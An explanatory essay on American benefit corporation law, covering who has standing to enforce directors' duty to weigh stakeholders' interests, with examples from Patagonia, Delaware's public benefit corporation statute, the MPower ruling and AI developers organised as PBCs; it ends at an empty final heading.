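# Who can enforce duties to weigh other people's interests: companies, AI developers and AI systems

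## Why can people whose interests a company must weigh usually not sue it?

A company's directors make decisions that affect its stakeholders, who include shareholders, employees, customers, suppliers, people who live near its plants and the wider public. American company law has traditionally had directors run the business for the shareholders. Since about 2010, between 30 and 40 states have also let businesses choose to be benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must consider or balance other interests as well. Delaware, the legal home of most American public companies, passed its own version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2013. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have taken that form.

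Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a balancing duty, which requires them to weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of affected people (stakeholders who hold no shares) and a stated public benefit against one another. Affected people usually cannot sue to enforce this duty. A legislature can require directors to consider someone's interests without giving that person the right to sue if the directors fail to do so.

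### Patagonia's remote workers

In 2012 the outdoor clothing company Patagonia became one of the first businesses to take California's benefit corporation form. Its charter lists a just, equitable and supportive working environment among its purposes. In June 2024 it gave ninety employees who answered customers' calls from home 72 hours to choose between moving to one of seven cities and resigning with severance pay. None of the cities was in California, where Patagonia has its headquarters. A spokesperson said the change was crucial to team culture and that the customer service team had been 200 to 300 percent overstaffed.

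Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, a law professor's critique of benefit corporations, points out that shareholders had standing to sue over the charter's promises but these workers did not. Patagonia's shares belong to an environmental nonprofit and to a trust that the founding family controls, and neither is an obvious candidate to sue on behalf of ninety call-centre workers. Joo doubts that even a shareholder could have won, because the promises are so vague.

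The workers may have had ordinary claims under their contracts or employment law, but they couldn't sue on the ground that the directors had failed to weigh their interests. A family living next to a benefit corporation's factory would be in a weaker position, because it wouldn't have an employment contract either.

### Who can take directors to court

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who manages another's affairs. Frederick Alexander, a Delaware lawyer who helped to draft the state's public benefit corporation statute, writes in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) that directors must traditionally manage the company prudently and unselfishly to create a financial return for shareholders. If directors fail to do so, only someone with standing, the legal entitlement to bring that particular claim, can sue them. A decision can badly harm a person who has no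 standing to challenge it.

A shareholder can sue in two ways. In a direct suit, she sues over a wrong to herself, such as being stopped from voting by the board, and keeps any money she recovers. In a derivative suit, she sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors, and the money goes to the company. If the directors sell company land to a friend at half its value, every share loses a little value, but the claim belongs to the company because the land was the company's.

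In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that whether a suit is direct or derivative depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. The plaintiffs had owned shares in an investment bank, and complained that a 22-day delay in its takeover had cost them the use of their $90 a share. The court found that they had no claim of either kind, because they had no right to the money before the deal closed. It also said that a shareholder who sues directly must show that the directors owed the duty to her. An employee who wants to sue over the balancing duty has trouble showing this, and she can't bring a derivative suit because she owns no shares.

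A plaintiff who owns shares still faces several obstacles in a derivative suit, according to *Direct and Derivative Shareholder Claims* (2025), a law review article. In practice, she must show that more than half of the directors have a conflict of interest, because otherwise the board decides whether the company sues. The board can also appoint a committee to take over the suit. Only current shareholders can pursue it, so a merger that buys them out effectively ends the claim.

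If she gets through all this, she still faces the business judgment rule, the courts' presumption that informed, disinterested directors acted properly. Judges who apply it do not ask whether the decision was a good one. Joo's most striking example is *Kahn v. Sullivan*. Occidental Petroleum's board had decided to build a $50 million museum for the personal art collection of the company's chief executive, Armand Hammer, and pledged another $35 million to run it. Shareholders sued, and the courts sided with the board, finding it enough that the museum might bring the company some good will.

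Lawyers disagree about how much of the duty to shareholders survives this. Joo thinks almost nothing does. The usual counterexample is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), in which a Delaware court struck down a plan that Craigslist's founders had adopted to keep eBay from gaining control. The founders had said openly that they weren't interested in making more money from the site. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, reads the case as confirming that shareholders come first. Joo replies that, as Strine carefully words the duty, a director breaches it by admitting to another motive, so it is mostly a duty to keep quiet about such motives. He seems right about how seldom a shareholder could win on this ground alone. But shareholders, unlike the other people a company affects, also elect the directors and can sue over self-dealing.

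### Duties to people and duties about people

Discussions of this subject often confuse three things: whom directors owe a duty to, whom the duty merely concerns, and who has a right to enforce it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an example that illustrates the differences. A man promises his friend that he will look after the friend's aged mother while the friend is away. The promise concerns the mother, but the man made it to her son. Hart thought that the right belonged to the son, who can hold the man to the promise or release him from it, while the mother only stands to benefit.

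In a benefit corporation, the affected people are in the mother's position and the shareholders are roughly in the son's. But the son presumably cares about his mother, while the shareholders may not care about the affected people.

Hart generalised this into the will theory of rights, under which a right-holder is whoever controls the duty and so can waive it, enforce it after a breach or let the breach go. On this view, directors do not owe the balancing duty to the people affected, so Patagonia's workers had no right, whatever the charter promised them. The theory also implies that, strictly speaking, the company holds the right even when a single shareholder sues to enforce it. She can't forgive the directors on the company's behalf, and the board may be able to take control of her suit.

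Under the rival interest theory, the right-holder is whoever the duty protects. Joseph Raz, one of its best-known defenders, held that a person has a right when one of her interests is reason enough to put someone else under a duty. The standard argument for the theory is that a newborn can't waive or enforce anything, yet most people would say it has a right to care. A will theorist can answer that a guardian exercises the control for the child. That answer doesn't carry over well to benefit corporations, because a guardian sues in the child's name and for the child's sake, while a shareholder sues in the company's name and may not care about the workers at all.

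On the interest theory, then, the workers might have had a right that they could not enforce. The directors had to consider the workers' interests but could lawfully decide against them, so each worker had at most a right to have her interests considered, not a right to keep her job. Critics of the interest theory would add that it implies too many rights, since nearly every useful law protects an enormous number of people a little.

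A court can't use either theory to decide who may sue. The interest theory is still more useful here, because it allows for the complaint that a duty owed to workers lacks an enforcer. That complaint can hardly arise under the will theory, which holds that a duty isn't owed to workers if they can't enforce it.

### Creditors and "other constituencies"

Among people who hold no shares, creditors have come closest to getting standing. The leading case is *North American Catholic v. Gheewalla*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2007. An educational foundation claimed that the company Clearwire owed it money and that Clearwire's directors had used their power to favour the agenda of the bank Goldman Sachs. The foundation sued the directors directly and lost. The court held that creditors have no direct claim for breach of fiduciary duty, even when the company is insolvent, as the law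 professor Larry Ribstein reported in *The Gheewalla Case* (2007), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Creditors of an insolvent company may sue derivatively, on the company's behalf, but the foundation had given up that option.

The court reasoned that creditors already have contracts and other bodies of law to protect them, and that directors need definite guidance about whom they serve, according to a summary by the law firm Edwards Angell (2007).

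When a company can't pay its debts, its creditors can sue derivatively because whatever it recovers goes to them before its shareholders. They have in effect taken the shareholders' place. In *Quadrant Structured Prods. Co., Ltd. v. Vertin* (2015), as summarised by Justia, the Delaware Court of Chancery required a creditor to prove that the company was insolvent when the suit began. A creditor of an insolvent company has standing because a fall in the company's value is her loss. A neighbour who breathes the company's smoke may lose much more, but that loss never gives him standing to sue derivatively.

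Company law mentioned employees, customers and neighbours well before benefit corporations existed. In the 1980s, during a wave of hostile takeovers, states began to pass constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Alexander counted 33 states with one in 2016. Delaware has never had one (Open Casebook, *Constituency Statutes*, 2024). Nearly all of these statutes have only ever permitted directors to consider those interests. Connecticut's original 1988 statute required directors of certain companies to do so, but the legislature changed the wording to "may" in 2010.

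These statutes gave the constituencies no right to sue. Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues (2015), in *Institutional Investing When Shareholders Are Not Supreme*, looked for court decisions on them from 1983 to 2013 and found 47. By Alexander's account of the study, none of the 47 recognised an enforceable right for anyone but shareholders, and in twelve, a small number for thirty years and thirteen jurisdictions, the judges expressly refused one. They reasoned that a director who may consider creditors or employees may also choose not to, so she breaches no duty by ignoring them. Pennsylvania's legislature made a similar rule explicit for nonprofit corporations. According to Justia's *2015 Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes* (2015), the provisions on how boards exercise their powers create no "basis for standing to sue" the directors.

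That reasoning doesn't apply to a benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, because that duty is mandatory. Lawmakers therefore stated explicitly in the benefit corporation statutes that affected people can't sue to enforce it.

Alexander quotes a law professor on how directors might use a constituency statute. A company in a declining industrial town gets a takeover offer of $21 a share. The board turns it down because the deal would be bad for the employees, the town and the environment. Then the bidder offers $25, and the board accepts. The board has used the employees and the town to get a higher price, and none of them can do anything about it.

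### Berle and Dodd

Two American law professors had argued about this danger half a century earlier. In 1931 Adolf Berle wrote that directors hold their powers in trust for the shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, answered that this was too narrow. He argued that the law permits and encourages business because business serves the community, and that the law had long treated innkeepers and railways that way. He also argued that a company is distinct from its shareholders, so its managers are trustees of the institution and may run it as a responsible person would. Dodd quoted Owen Young of General Electric, who thought he had obligations to the company's workers, its customers and the public as well as to its fifty-odd thousand shareholders.

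Dodd asked whether the law allows managers to behave this way, and left open whether they would. Managers might side too closely with capital, or less scrupulous competitors might make such behavior too expensive. Asking managers to serve groups whose interests conflict might also set them an impossible task and give them "dangerous powers".

Berle (1932) replied that Dodd's case was sound as economics and social theory, and that he had made it himself two years before, but that nothing existed to make managers do what Dodd hoped for. If lawyers loosened the duty to shareholders in the meantime, he argued, managers would answer to nobody and serve their own interests. He therefore wanted to keep that duty until somebody could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". The alternative, he thought, was for each group to take what it could by force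 or threat, with workers striking and consumers learning to boycott.

Berle championed shareholders, but he also expected workers, customers and the community to win claims of their own eventually, and wanted the law to leave room for them. Berle (1962) went further and described big business as existing under "a tacit social contract". In 1932 his concern was that enforcement should come first.

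The constituency statutes let directors weigh other people's interests without creating an enforceable scheme to protect those people, so they are a fair test of Berle's warning. Joo cites a 2022 working paper by Jitendra Aswani and colleagues, who found that companies in states with these statutes gave shareholders less priority without paying more attention to anyone else, as Berle would have expected. Shareholders don't seem to have minded. Geczy and colleagues found no significant change in how pension funds and endowments invested once the statutes applied, and Alexander cites a 1993 study that found no significant effect on share prices. Perhaps the business judgment rule had already given directors most of the freedom that Berle wanted to keep from them, so the statutes took little away from shareholders.

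### The case for keeping affected people out

Company lawyers have serious reasons for not letting affected people sue over directors' decisions. One is that those people's demands conflict. A Patagonia employee complained in 2024 that the company would rather spend its money on the world than on its own people. Patagonia's charter promises a supportive workplace, but it also commits one percent of revenue to environmental groups. If both the employees and the environmental groups could sue, the board might satisfy one and lose in court to the other. According to Alexander, the American Bar Association's Committee on Corporate Laws worried in 1990 that directors who had to balance everybody's interests would make worse decisions.

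Nuisance suits are another worry. Almost anyone can say that a large company's decision affects them, and a company may pay to end even a hopeless suit if fighting it costs more. Judges would also have to second-guess business decisions when they already know how those decisions turned out, and settle questions their training doesn't equip them to answer, such as how many jobs a cleaner river is worth.

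The limits on who can sue are easier to accept if affected people have good protection elsewhere. Alexander, who chaired the Delaware bar committee that considered benefit corporations, recalls an initial consensus that other laws and regulations should protect society and the environment, and that company law should stay as it was.

But contracts and regulation leave gaps. A contract protects only the people who have one, and only as far as their bargaining power allowed. The court's reasoning in *Gheewalla* applies much better to a bank that lends to a company than to a family that lives downwind of it. Regulators mostly deal with harms that legislators have already noticed, and sometimes they can't act even on those. In 1932, for example, Dodd noted that the Supreme Court treated minimum wage laws as invalid. Many decisions that hurt people badly are also legal, quite possibly including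 Patagonia's ultimatum.

Worries about nuisance suits and meddling judges are better reasons to limit suits than to bar them completely. Shareholders bring nuisance suits too, and the law has responded by making derivative suits difficult, not by abolishing them. Conflict between the groups a company must consider is a harder problem, because screening plaintiffs doesn't remove it. The problem is smaller if courts ask only whether the board considered a group's interests at all. A judge can answer that question about workers without deciding whether their interests outweigh the environment's.

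### AI developers and their models

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors have a balancing duty. Their decisions affect many people who have never used a chatbot, such as a translator whose clients have switched to one or a household beside a new data centre. Few of the people affected own shares in either company, and many have no contract with either.

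Both developers also publish a model specification, a document on how their AI models should behave, including toward third parties. A model negotiating a lease for a landlord, for example, should give some weight to the tenant's interests. The tenant may not know she is dealing with a model. She can't sue it, because it is not a legal person. The developer made her no promise and can rewrite the specification.

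## Who may sue under a benefit corporation statute, and what must they prove?

Many states copied their benefit corporation statutes from a model law drafted by B Lab, a nonprofit that also charges companies to certify them as socially responsible. The model law lists everyone who may sue, and the list excludes most people without shares. Delaware wrote its own statute, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI and requires plaintiffs to own a minimum amount of stock.

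### The model law's list of plaintiffs

Under the model law, a benefit corporation must have the purpose of creating "general public benefit". It may also choose specific benefits to pursue, such as the supportive working environment Patagonia chose. Its directors must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, employees, customers, the community and the environment.

The model law's enforcement clause, which Prince reprints in *B Lab Statutory Model*, allows only one kind of suit over a benefit corporation's failure to pursue public benefit or its breach of any duty in the statute. This is the benefit enforcement proceeding, which the model law creates for this purpose. The restriction covers only duties that come from the statute, so a worker can still sue over unpaid wages and a neighbour over a poisoned well, as they could with any other company.

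Under the next part of the clause, a benefit corporation never has to pay damages for failing to pursue or create public benefit. The model law also protects directors from damages unless the charter provides otherwise, as Joo points out. A plaintiff who wins can therefore get little more than a court order requiring the company to do what it had promised. This limit is defensible because courts had no experience calculating damages for a failure to benefit society, and companies might have avoided the form if it came with open-ended liability.

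The clause then lists who may bring the proceeding. Maine adopted it in 2019, and the Maine Legislature's *Right of action* gives the full list. The company itself comes first. Its board would have to approve the suit, which a new board might do in order to sue the directors it replaced. Everyone else on the list has to sue derivatively.

Shareholders can sue if they hold at least 2 percent of a class of shares, alone or as a group. Suppose a Maine bakery company is a benefit corporation with 100,000 shares, all of one class. Its board closes the only bakery in a small town without ever discussing what will happen to the town. An employee who owns 1,000 shares, or 1 percent, can't sue alone, but she can sue together with a colleague who owns another 1,000. The mayor, the customers and the employees without shares can't sue.

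The model law requires 2 percent of a class of shares, not of the whole company, so someone with only a few shares can sue if the class is small. If the bakery had issued a separate class of 500 shares to its workers, anyone with ten of them could sue. The plaintiffs must have held their 2 percent when the board acted, so nobody can qualify by buying shares afterwards. Shares that a broker or other nominee holds for an investor count as the investor's.

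A director can sue even if she owns no shares, and she probably knows more than any shareholder about what the board discussed. People who hold 5 percent of a parent company can sue over its subsidiary. Without that rule, a conglomerate that bought the whole bakery company would be the only shareholder able to sue. The rule doesn't help small investors much, though, since 5 percent of a conglomerate worth $50 billion costs $2.5 billion.

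Finally, a company can give other people the right to sue by naming them in its articles or bylaws. This is the only way affected people can sue. The bakery could have chosen to name the town council or a union, but a company that is likely to treat a town badly is not very likely to give the town that right.

If the two employees did bring a proceeding, they could claim that the bakery failed to pursue public benefit. Joo thinks such a claim is hopeless, because general public benefit could include almost anything, so a company can hardly fail to create some. They would do better to claim that the directors breached their duty to consider the town, since the board never discussed it. Even then, they would have to overcome the business judgment rule, which the model law incorporates. If they did, the judge could order the board to consider the town, but the board could still close the bakery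 after doing so.

The employees might look for evidence in the company's annual benefit report, which must assess the company's social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. But the model law doesn't require anyone to audit the report. Joo notes that the law also sets no penalty for filing an inaccurate report or not filing one.

Some states have changed the list of who may sue. Indiana kept the thresholds of 2 and 5 percent, according to FindLaw (2024), but in California owning one share is enough to sue, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* (2025). A California court may also make the company's side reimburse the plaintiff's reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees, if it finds that the failure to comply was unjustified. Massachusetts also lets any shareholder sue, and a company there can name extra plaintiffs in a shareholder agreement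 as well as in its articles or bylaws, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* section. California and Massachusetts both kept the bar on damages against the company.

California's rule would matter most in a listed company, where an environmental group could buy a share in advance and sue later if needed. It did not help Patagonia's remote workers, who could not buy a share.

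### Delaware's balancing duty and its safe harbour

A Delaware public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public.

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the directors' balancing duty, which extends to everyone the company's conduct materially affects. On its face, this requires more than the model law's duty to consider people's interests. A director who has thought about the neighbours and then ignored them has considered their interests but arguably has not balanced them against anything.

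Under section 365(b), however, a director has no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or the company's effect on that person. In Hart's example, a man promises his friend that he will look after the friend's mother. Section 365(b) is like a written agreement between the two friends that the man owes the mother nothing. The directors must still balance the interests of people the company affects, but they owe that duty to the company and its shareholders.

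The second half of section 365(b) is a safe harbour, a rule that treats directors as having met their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board is deciding whether to release an AI model that will put many translators out of work. If the directors read a good report on the likely effects and none of them stands to gain improperly, they will almost certainly have met their duties, even if they release the model against the report's advice.

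Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balancing duty, unless it would also have done so in an ordinary company. In an ordinary company, a director's shares are meant to align her interests with the shareholders'. When she has to weigh shareholders' interests against other people's, the same shares give her a stake in one side, so she might not have counted as "disinterested". Without some such rule, nearly every director paid in stock would have a conflict, and the safe harbour would protect almost nobody. But the rule does not account for the most common reason why a director might undervalue other people's interests.

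Section 365(c) also protects directors' own money. Delaware lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Plaintiffs in company cases therefore try hard to show bad faith. Under section 365(c), unless the charter provides otherwise, a director's failure to balance interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty if she has no conflict of interest. This applies both to exculpation and to the rules on when a company may cover her legal costs. If a company has an exculpation clause and keeps this default rule, a shareholder who proved that the board had done no balancing would still be unlikely to collect damages from the directors.

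Delaware requires less reporting than the model law. Section 366 requires the company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the company must publish the statement or use an outside standard only if its charter or bylaws require it. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, thought that Anthropic's arrangements gave it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. That leeway also makes it hard for a shareholder to show that the company has fallen short, because the board chose the standards.

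### Two million dollars of stock

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The $2 million minimum therefore applies to listed companies worth more than $100 million.

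The limit applies to every suit to enforce the duty, direct or derivative. Delaware's statute does not separately authorize suits by directors or by people whom the company names in its charter. So a director who owns no stock could sue under Maine's statute but apparently not under Delaware's.

For Anthropic, the $2 million threshold is far lower than the 2 percent threshold. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). At that price, an investor needed 24,097 shares to reach $2 million, while 2 percent of the company would have cost $30 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, which raised the company's value to about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Two percent was then worth $35 billion, but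 20,583 shares, about one 875,000th of the company, were enough to sue.

Listing therefore cut the cost of qualifying as a plaintiff by a factor of about 15,000, at the offer price. A pension fund or a well-endowed charity could now qualify alone, and a hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could qualify together. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, so its shareholders still need the full 2 percent.

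The right to sue helps only people who have money to invest. A translator whose clients have switched to Claude would have to invest $2 million in Anthropic, or find other shareholders willing to join her, before she could sue. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board probably couldn't sue based on its shareholding alone, because it holds a single share with no economic rights.

A plaintiff who sues derivatively must also satisfy section 327 of Delaware's company law, which generally requires her to have owned stock at the time of the decision she challenges. If Anthropic's board makes a reckless decision in March, an advocacy group that buys its first shares in April can't bring a derivative suit over it. But as the two sections are worded, someone who owned one share in March could buy the rest of her $2 million in stock in April and then sue, because the $2 million test applies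 only on the day of filing. The model law is stricter because its plaintiffs must have held the full 2 percent when the directors acted.

Section 327 doesn't apply to direct suits, but *Tooley* makes it hard for a shareholder to sue directly over the balancing duty, because harm to translators or neighbours isn't a wrong to the shareholder.

### MPower's rescue

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors in July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Its authors work at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its share offering. The company in the case was MPower Financing, which has lent more than $600 million to international students for study in North America.

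In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the defendants asked the judge, Nathan Cook, to dismiss the case before any evidence came in, so he had to take the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them. The plaintiffs alleged that MPower's loan terms required it to have at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and that it had tried to raise money by selling shares and failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about 25 percent of its stock, and they offered $20 million of urgently needed financing.

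In return, the funds wanted to convert their debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price that later rose to $2.25. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50. The conversion would give the funds nearly 85 percent of the company and reduce everyone else's stake from about 75 percent to 15 percent.

The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors who had no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for an offer that would dilute the other shareholders less. Rival bidders had nine days to study the company's papers and submit terms. A group of existing shareholders offered to put up $20 million, but the adviser turned them away. MPower's lawyer and chief executive had both favoured a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to ask for one. The committee approved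 the deal in March without a shareholder vote.

Eleven investors, who together held nearly 30 percent of the common stock, sued the committee members for breach of duty and the two funds for helping them. They objected mainly to the dilution and argued that the adviser should have searched harder for a better deal. Their stake was far above the threshold in section 367, which the opinion doesn't discuss.

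### Why the balancing duty helped the directors

In an ordinary company, the investors would have had a more promising case. Since *Revlon*, a 1986 decision about the sale of the cosmetics company, Delaware directors who sell control of a company have had to seek the best price reasonably available for its shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. He said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum.

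MPower's directors argued that *Revlon* couldn't apply to a board with a balancing duty. In response, Cook distinguished the standard of conduct, which is how directors should act under the law, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge uses to decide whether they did. The two can be very different. For example, a teacher might tell pupils to write the best essay they can, and then pass every essay that isn't hopeless.

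As a standard of conduct, *Revlon* requires directors to get the best price. Cook held that this can't bind directors whom the statute requires to weigh other interests against price. He was less sure about *Revlon* as a standard of review. Judges normally apply the business judgment rule, but they apply enhanced scrutiny when directors sell control of a company, because such a sale can tempt even honest directors to put something else ahead of the shareholders. Under enhanced scrutiny, judges ask whether the directors' goal and the way they pursued it were reasonable. Cook didn't think that a company's public purpose removes the stakes of such a sale.

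Cook therefore raised the possibility of "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, his term for a test in which a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Suppose a public benefit corporation sold itself to a buyer who planned to drop its public purpose, rejecting one who would keep it but offered slightly less. A shareholder could ask a judge whether that choice was reasonable, and the judge would have to look at how the board had treated people other than shareholders. The test would strengthen enforcement, but probably only in sales of control and a few similar situations. Cook didn't decide whether the test exists, though he said MPower's investors would almost certainly have failed it.

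The investors lost because of the safe harbour. They conceded that the committee was disinterested and hadn't been grossly negligent. Gross negligence in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. If the business judgment rule sets the meaning of "informed", those concessions defeated their claim. Cook left open whether directors selling control might face a stricter test that requires reasonable efforts to inform themselves. He held that the investors failed this test too, because a public benefit corporation's directors must inform themselves about all the interests in section 365(a), and the investors had complained only about the shareholders' financial interests.

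This could cause trouble for people who sue for better reasons. A board might study the price of a deal thoroughly but never ask how the deal would affect the company's employees. A shareholder who sued over the employees would, like MPower's investors, have facts about only one of the interests that the board had to weigh. It would be strange if she lost for that reason, since a board that never considered the employees' interests can't have balanced them against anything. Cook may have meant only that a plaintiff has to say something about balancing, but his wording allows the harsher reading, and a later court will have to choose between the two readings.

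The investors argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they raised the point too late, in a brief filed after their complaint, and offered no facts to support it. They said they had no record to work from. Cook replied that they could have used a shareholder's right to inspect the company's books and had chosen not to.

A better-advised shareholder would presumably inspect the company's books before suing. Her findings would depend on what the board had written down. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) said of the ruling that the benefit corporation form is "not a free pass" for directors, and advised them to keep a clear record that they had considered the relevant interests. This advice is sensible and may make some boards think harder about whom their decisions hurt. But a board can also produce such a record without changing any decision, and the record will then be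 the plaintiff's main evidence.

The last condition of the safe harbour, which excludes decisions that no sensible person would approve, was very easy to meet. Cook treated it as a question of waste, an old doctrine in company law that requires a plaintiff to prove, in effect, that the company got nothing for what it gave up. MPower got the financing it needed, so there was no waste.

Waste is a poor test for harm to affected people, because it compares what the company gave with what it received. If a factory saves $5 million a year by venting fumes over a neighbouring school, the test counts the company's savings but not the school's losses. A shareholder challenging the decision under the balancing duty would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, however bad the fumes were. Other laws may forbid the fumes.

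Cook also considered directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance interests, and thought a plaintiff could conceivably call this bad faith. He noted that section 365(c) seems to rule out that argument for purposes of exculpation, at least where the directors have no conflict of interest. MPower's lawyers hadn't relied on section 365(c), so he did not pursue the point.

The claim against the two funds failed along with the claim against the committee. Directors who meet the safe harbour's conditions have by law committed no breach, so an outsider can't have aided one. An exculpation clause, by contrast, only spares a director from paying for a breach, so a plaintiff may still be able to sue an outsider who knowingly helped with it. If a large investor pressed an AI developer's board to release a model that harmed the public, and the board made an informed and disinterested decision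 to release it, the safe harbour would also prevent a shareholder from suing the investor for aiding a breach of the balancing duty.

After *Drakes Landing*, a Delaware public benefit corporation in Twitter's position could turn down a buyer it didn't trust with much less fear of its shareholders. Benefit corporation laws were meant to free directors from having to seek the highest price, so defenders of the form can fairly call the ruling a success. But the same freedom protects a board that never thinks about the public, if nobody can plead facts showing this. The court never found out whether MPower's committee had thought about the students. The investors hadn't claimed that the deal would hurt the students, and the students had no standing to raise the question.

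## Why have suits to enforce the balancing duty been so rare?

Thousands of American companies have become benefit corporations since 2010. But as of 2025, scholars who follow them knew of no published court decision on whether a benefit corporation's directors had properly weighed other people's interests. Delaware's first ruling came in July 2026, thirteen years after the state began allowing benefit corporations. The MPower investors who brought that case mainly complained about their own money.

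### Counting the companies and the suits

Nobody knows how many benefit corporations there are. Ellen Berrey counted 7,704 that formed between 2010 and 2018. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) cites hers as the only comprehensive count. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual survey from New York University's Grunin Center, confirmed close to 7,000 from public records, including more than 3,000 in Colorado and more than 2,000 in New York. Many have probably closed, since only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing in April 2026. The survey found no complete public list in sixteen states, including Delaware.

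The evidence on suits is thinner. *Substance over Symbolism* (Chang, 2024) reported no benefit enforcement proceedings, relying on Mohsen Manesh, who had found no reported cases by 2019, and Christopher Hampson, who wrote in 2022 that such suits "seem not to have occurred". In *A Strong First Step* (2025), a reply to critics of his book on benefit corporations, Michael Dorff noted a "complete absence" of reported opinions on how these companies are governed.

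These scholars may have missed some suits, because cases that settle or that a trial judge dismisses without a written opinion are hard to find. Hampson told the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022) that he had found only one bankruptcy filing by a benefit corporation, Medolac Laboratories. There are thousands of benefit corporations, most of them small, so he probably missed some bankruptcies, and people searching for suits could have missed cases in the same way. Still, everyone who writes about the subject probably did not miss dozens of suits.

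### What a plaintiff would gain

Suppose a benefit corporation worth $100 million runs a plant that keeps its neighbours awake, and its directors have never discussed the noise. A shareholder with 2 percent of the stock could spend $1 million on a suit that has a 30 percent chance of making the company spend $5 million on soundproofing. If she wins, her stake loses $100,000 in value. She expects to lose about $1.03 million, which is her legal costs plus 30 percent of that $100,000. The neighbours expect to gain $1.5 million if the soundproofing is worth $5 million to them, but they can't sue.

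On those figures, the suit isn't obviously good for society either, because the shareholders pay for the neighbours' gain and the suit adds legal costs. If the soundproofing is worth $20 million to the neighbours, their expected gain rises to $6 million, but the shareholder still expects to lose $1.03 million because her loss doesn't depend on how badly the company treats its neighbours.

Shareholders in ordinary derivative suits seldom pay the legal costs themselves, because their lawyers usually work for a share of the money they recover. A suit over the balancing duty rarely produces damages to share. In the MPower case, according to Simmerman and colleagues, the judge suggested that an ordinary exculpation clause would have protected the directors. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, adds that directors who can't lose money might still fear an embarrassing court opinion,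 but that this threat weakens if lawyers have no reason to bring the case.

Allowing damages would not make these suits much more common. In a derivative suit, the plaintiff claims for the company's losses, but a company that ignores its neighbours' interests usually saves money by doing so.

Fee awards, in which a court makes the company pay a successful plaintiff's lawyers, would help more. California's courts can already grant them in some cases. If the shareholder in the example got her $1 million back whenever she won, her expected loss would still be about $736,000, because she would have a 70 percent chance of losing the case. A lawyer who paid the costs himself and collected a fee only if he won would need a fee of about $3.3 million to break even. If courts awarded that much, the shareholder's expected loss would fall to about $50,000, which a charity that owned shares might accept.

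Thirty percent is a high estimate, because a judge is more likely to order the board to consider the neighbours than to spend money on them. If the chance were 5 percent, the lawyer would need a fee of $20 million, four times the cost of the soundproofing.

The incentives are different at Anthropic, where a plaintiff needs only a tiny fraction of the stock. If a court made Anthropic spend $500 million on people it had harmed, a plaintiff with $2 million of stock would bear about $570 of the cost, at the first day's closing price. She would have almost no financial reason to side with the company, but she would still have to pay her lawyers. A foundation that already gives money to protect the public from AI might be willing to pay them.

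### Ownership thresholds and the safe harbour

The 2 percent ownership threshold for suing probably deters fewer suits than people think. Murray found it in only eight states in 2015. California and Massachusetts let any shareholder sue, yet scholars found no cases there either. Most benefit corporations are also small private companies, where many owners hold far more than 2 percent. The threshold matters more in a large private company such as OpenAI, where a 2 percent stake is very expensive.

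Judges' deference to directors is a bigger obstacle. After the MPower ruling, the law firm Akerman called Delaware's safe harbour a "potent basis" for getting shareholders' suits dismissed early. The business judgment rule also protects directors of ordinary companies, but shareholders still sue them frequently. Those plaintiffs often get around the rule by showing that a director had a conflict of interest, for example in selling company land to a friend. Directors who ignore the company's neighbours usually do so to save the company money, not to enrich themselves, so a plaintiff has no such conflict to show.

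### Patagonia's promises

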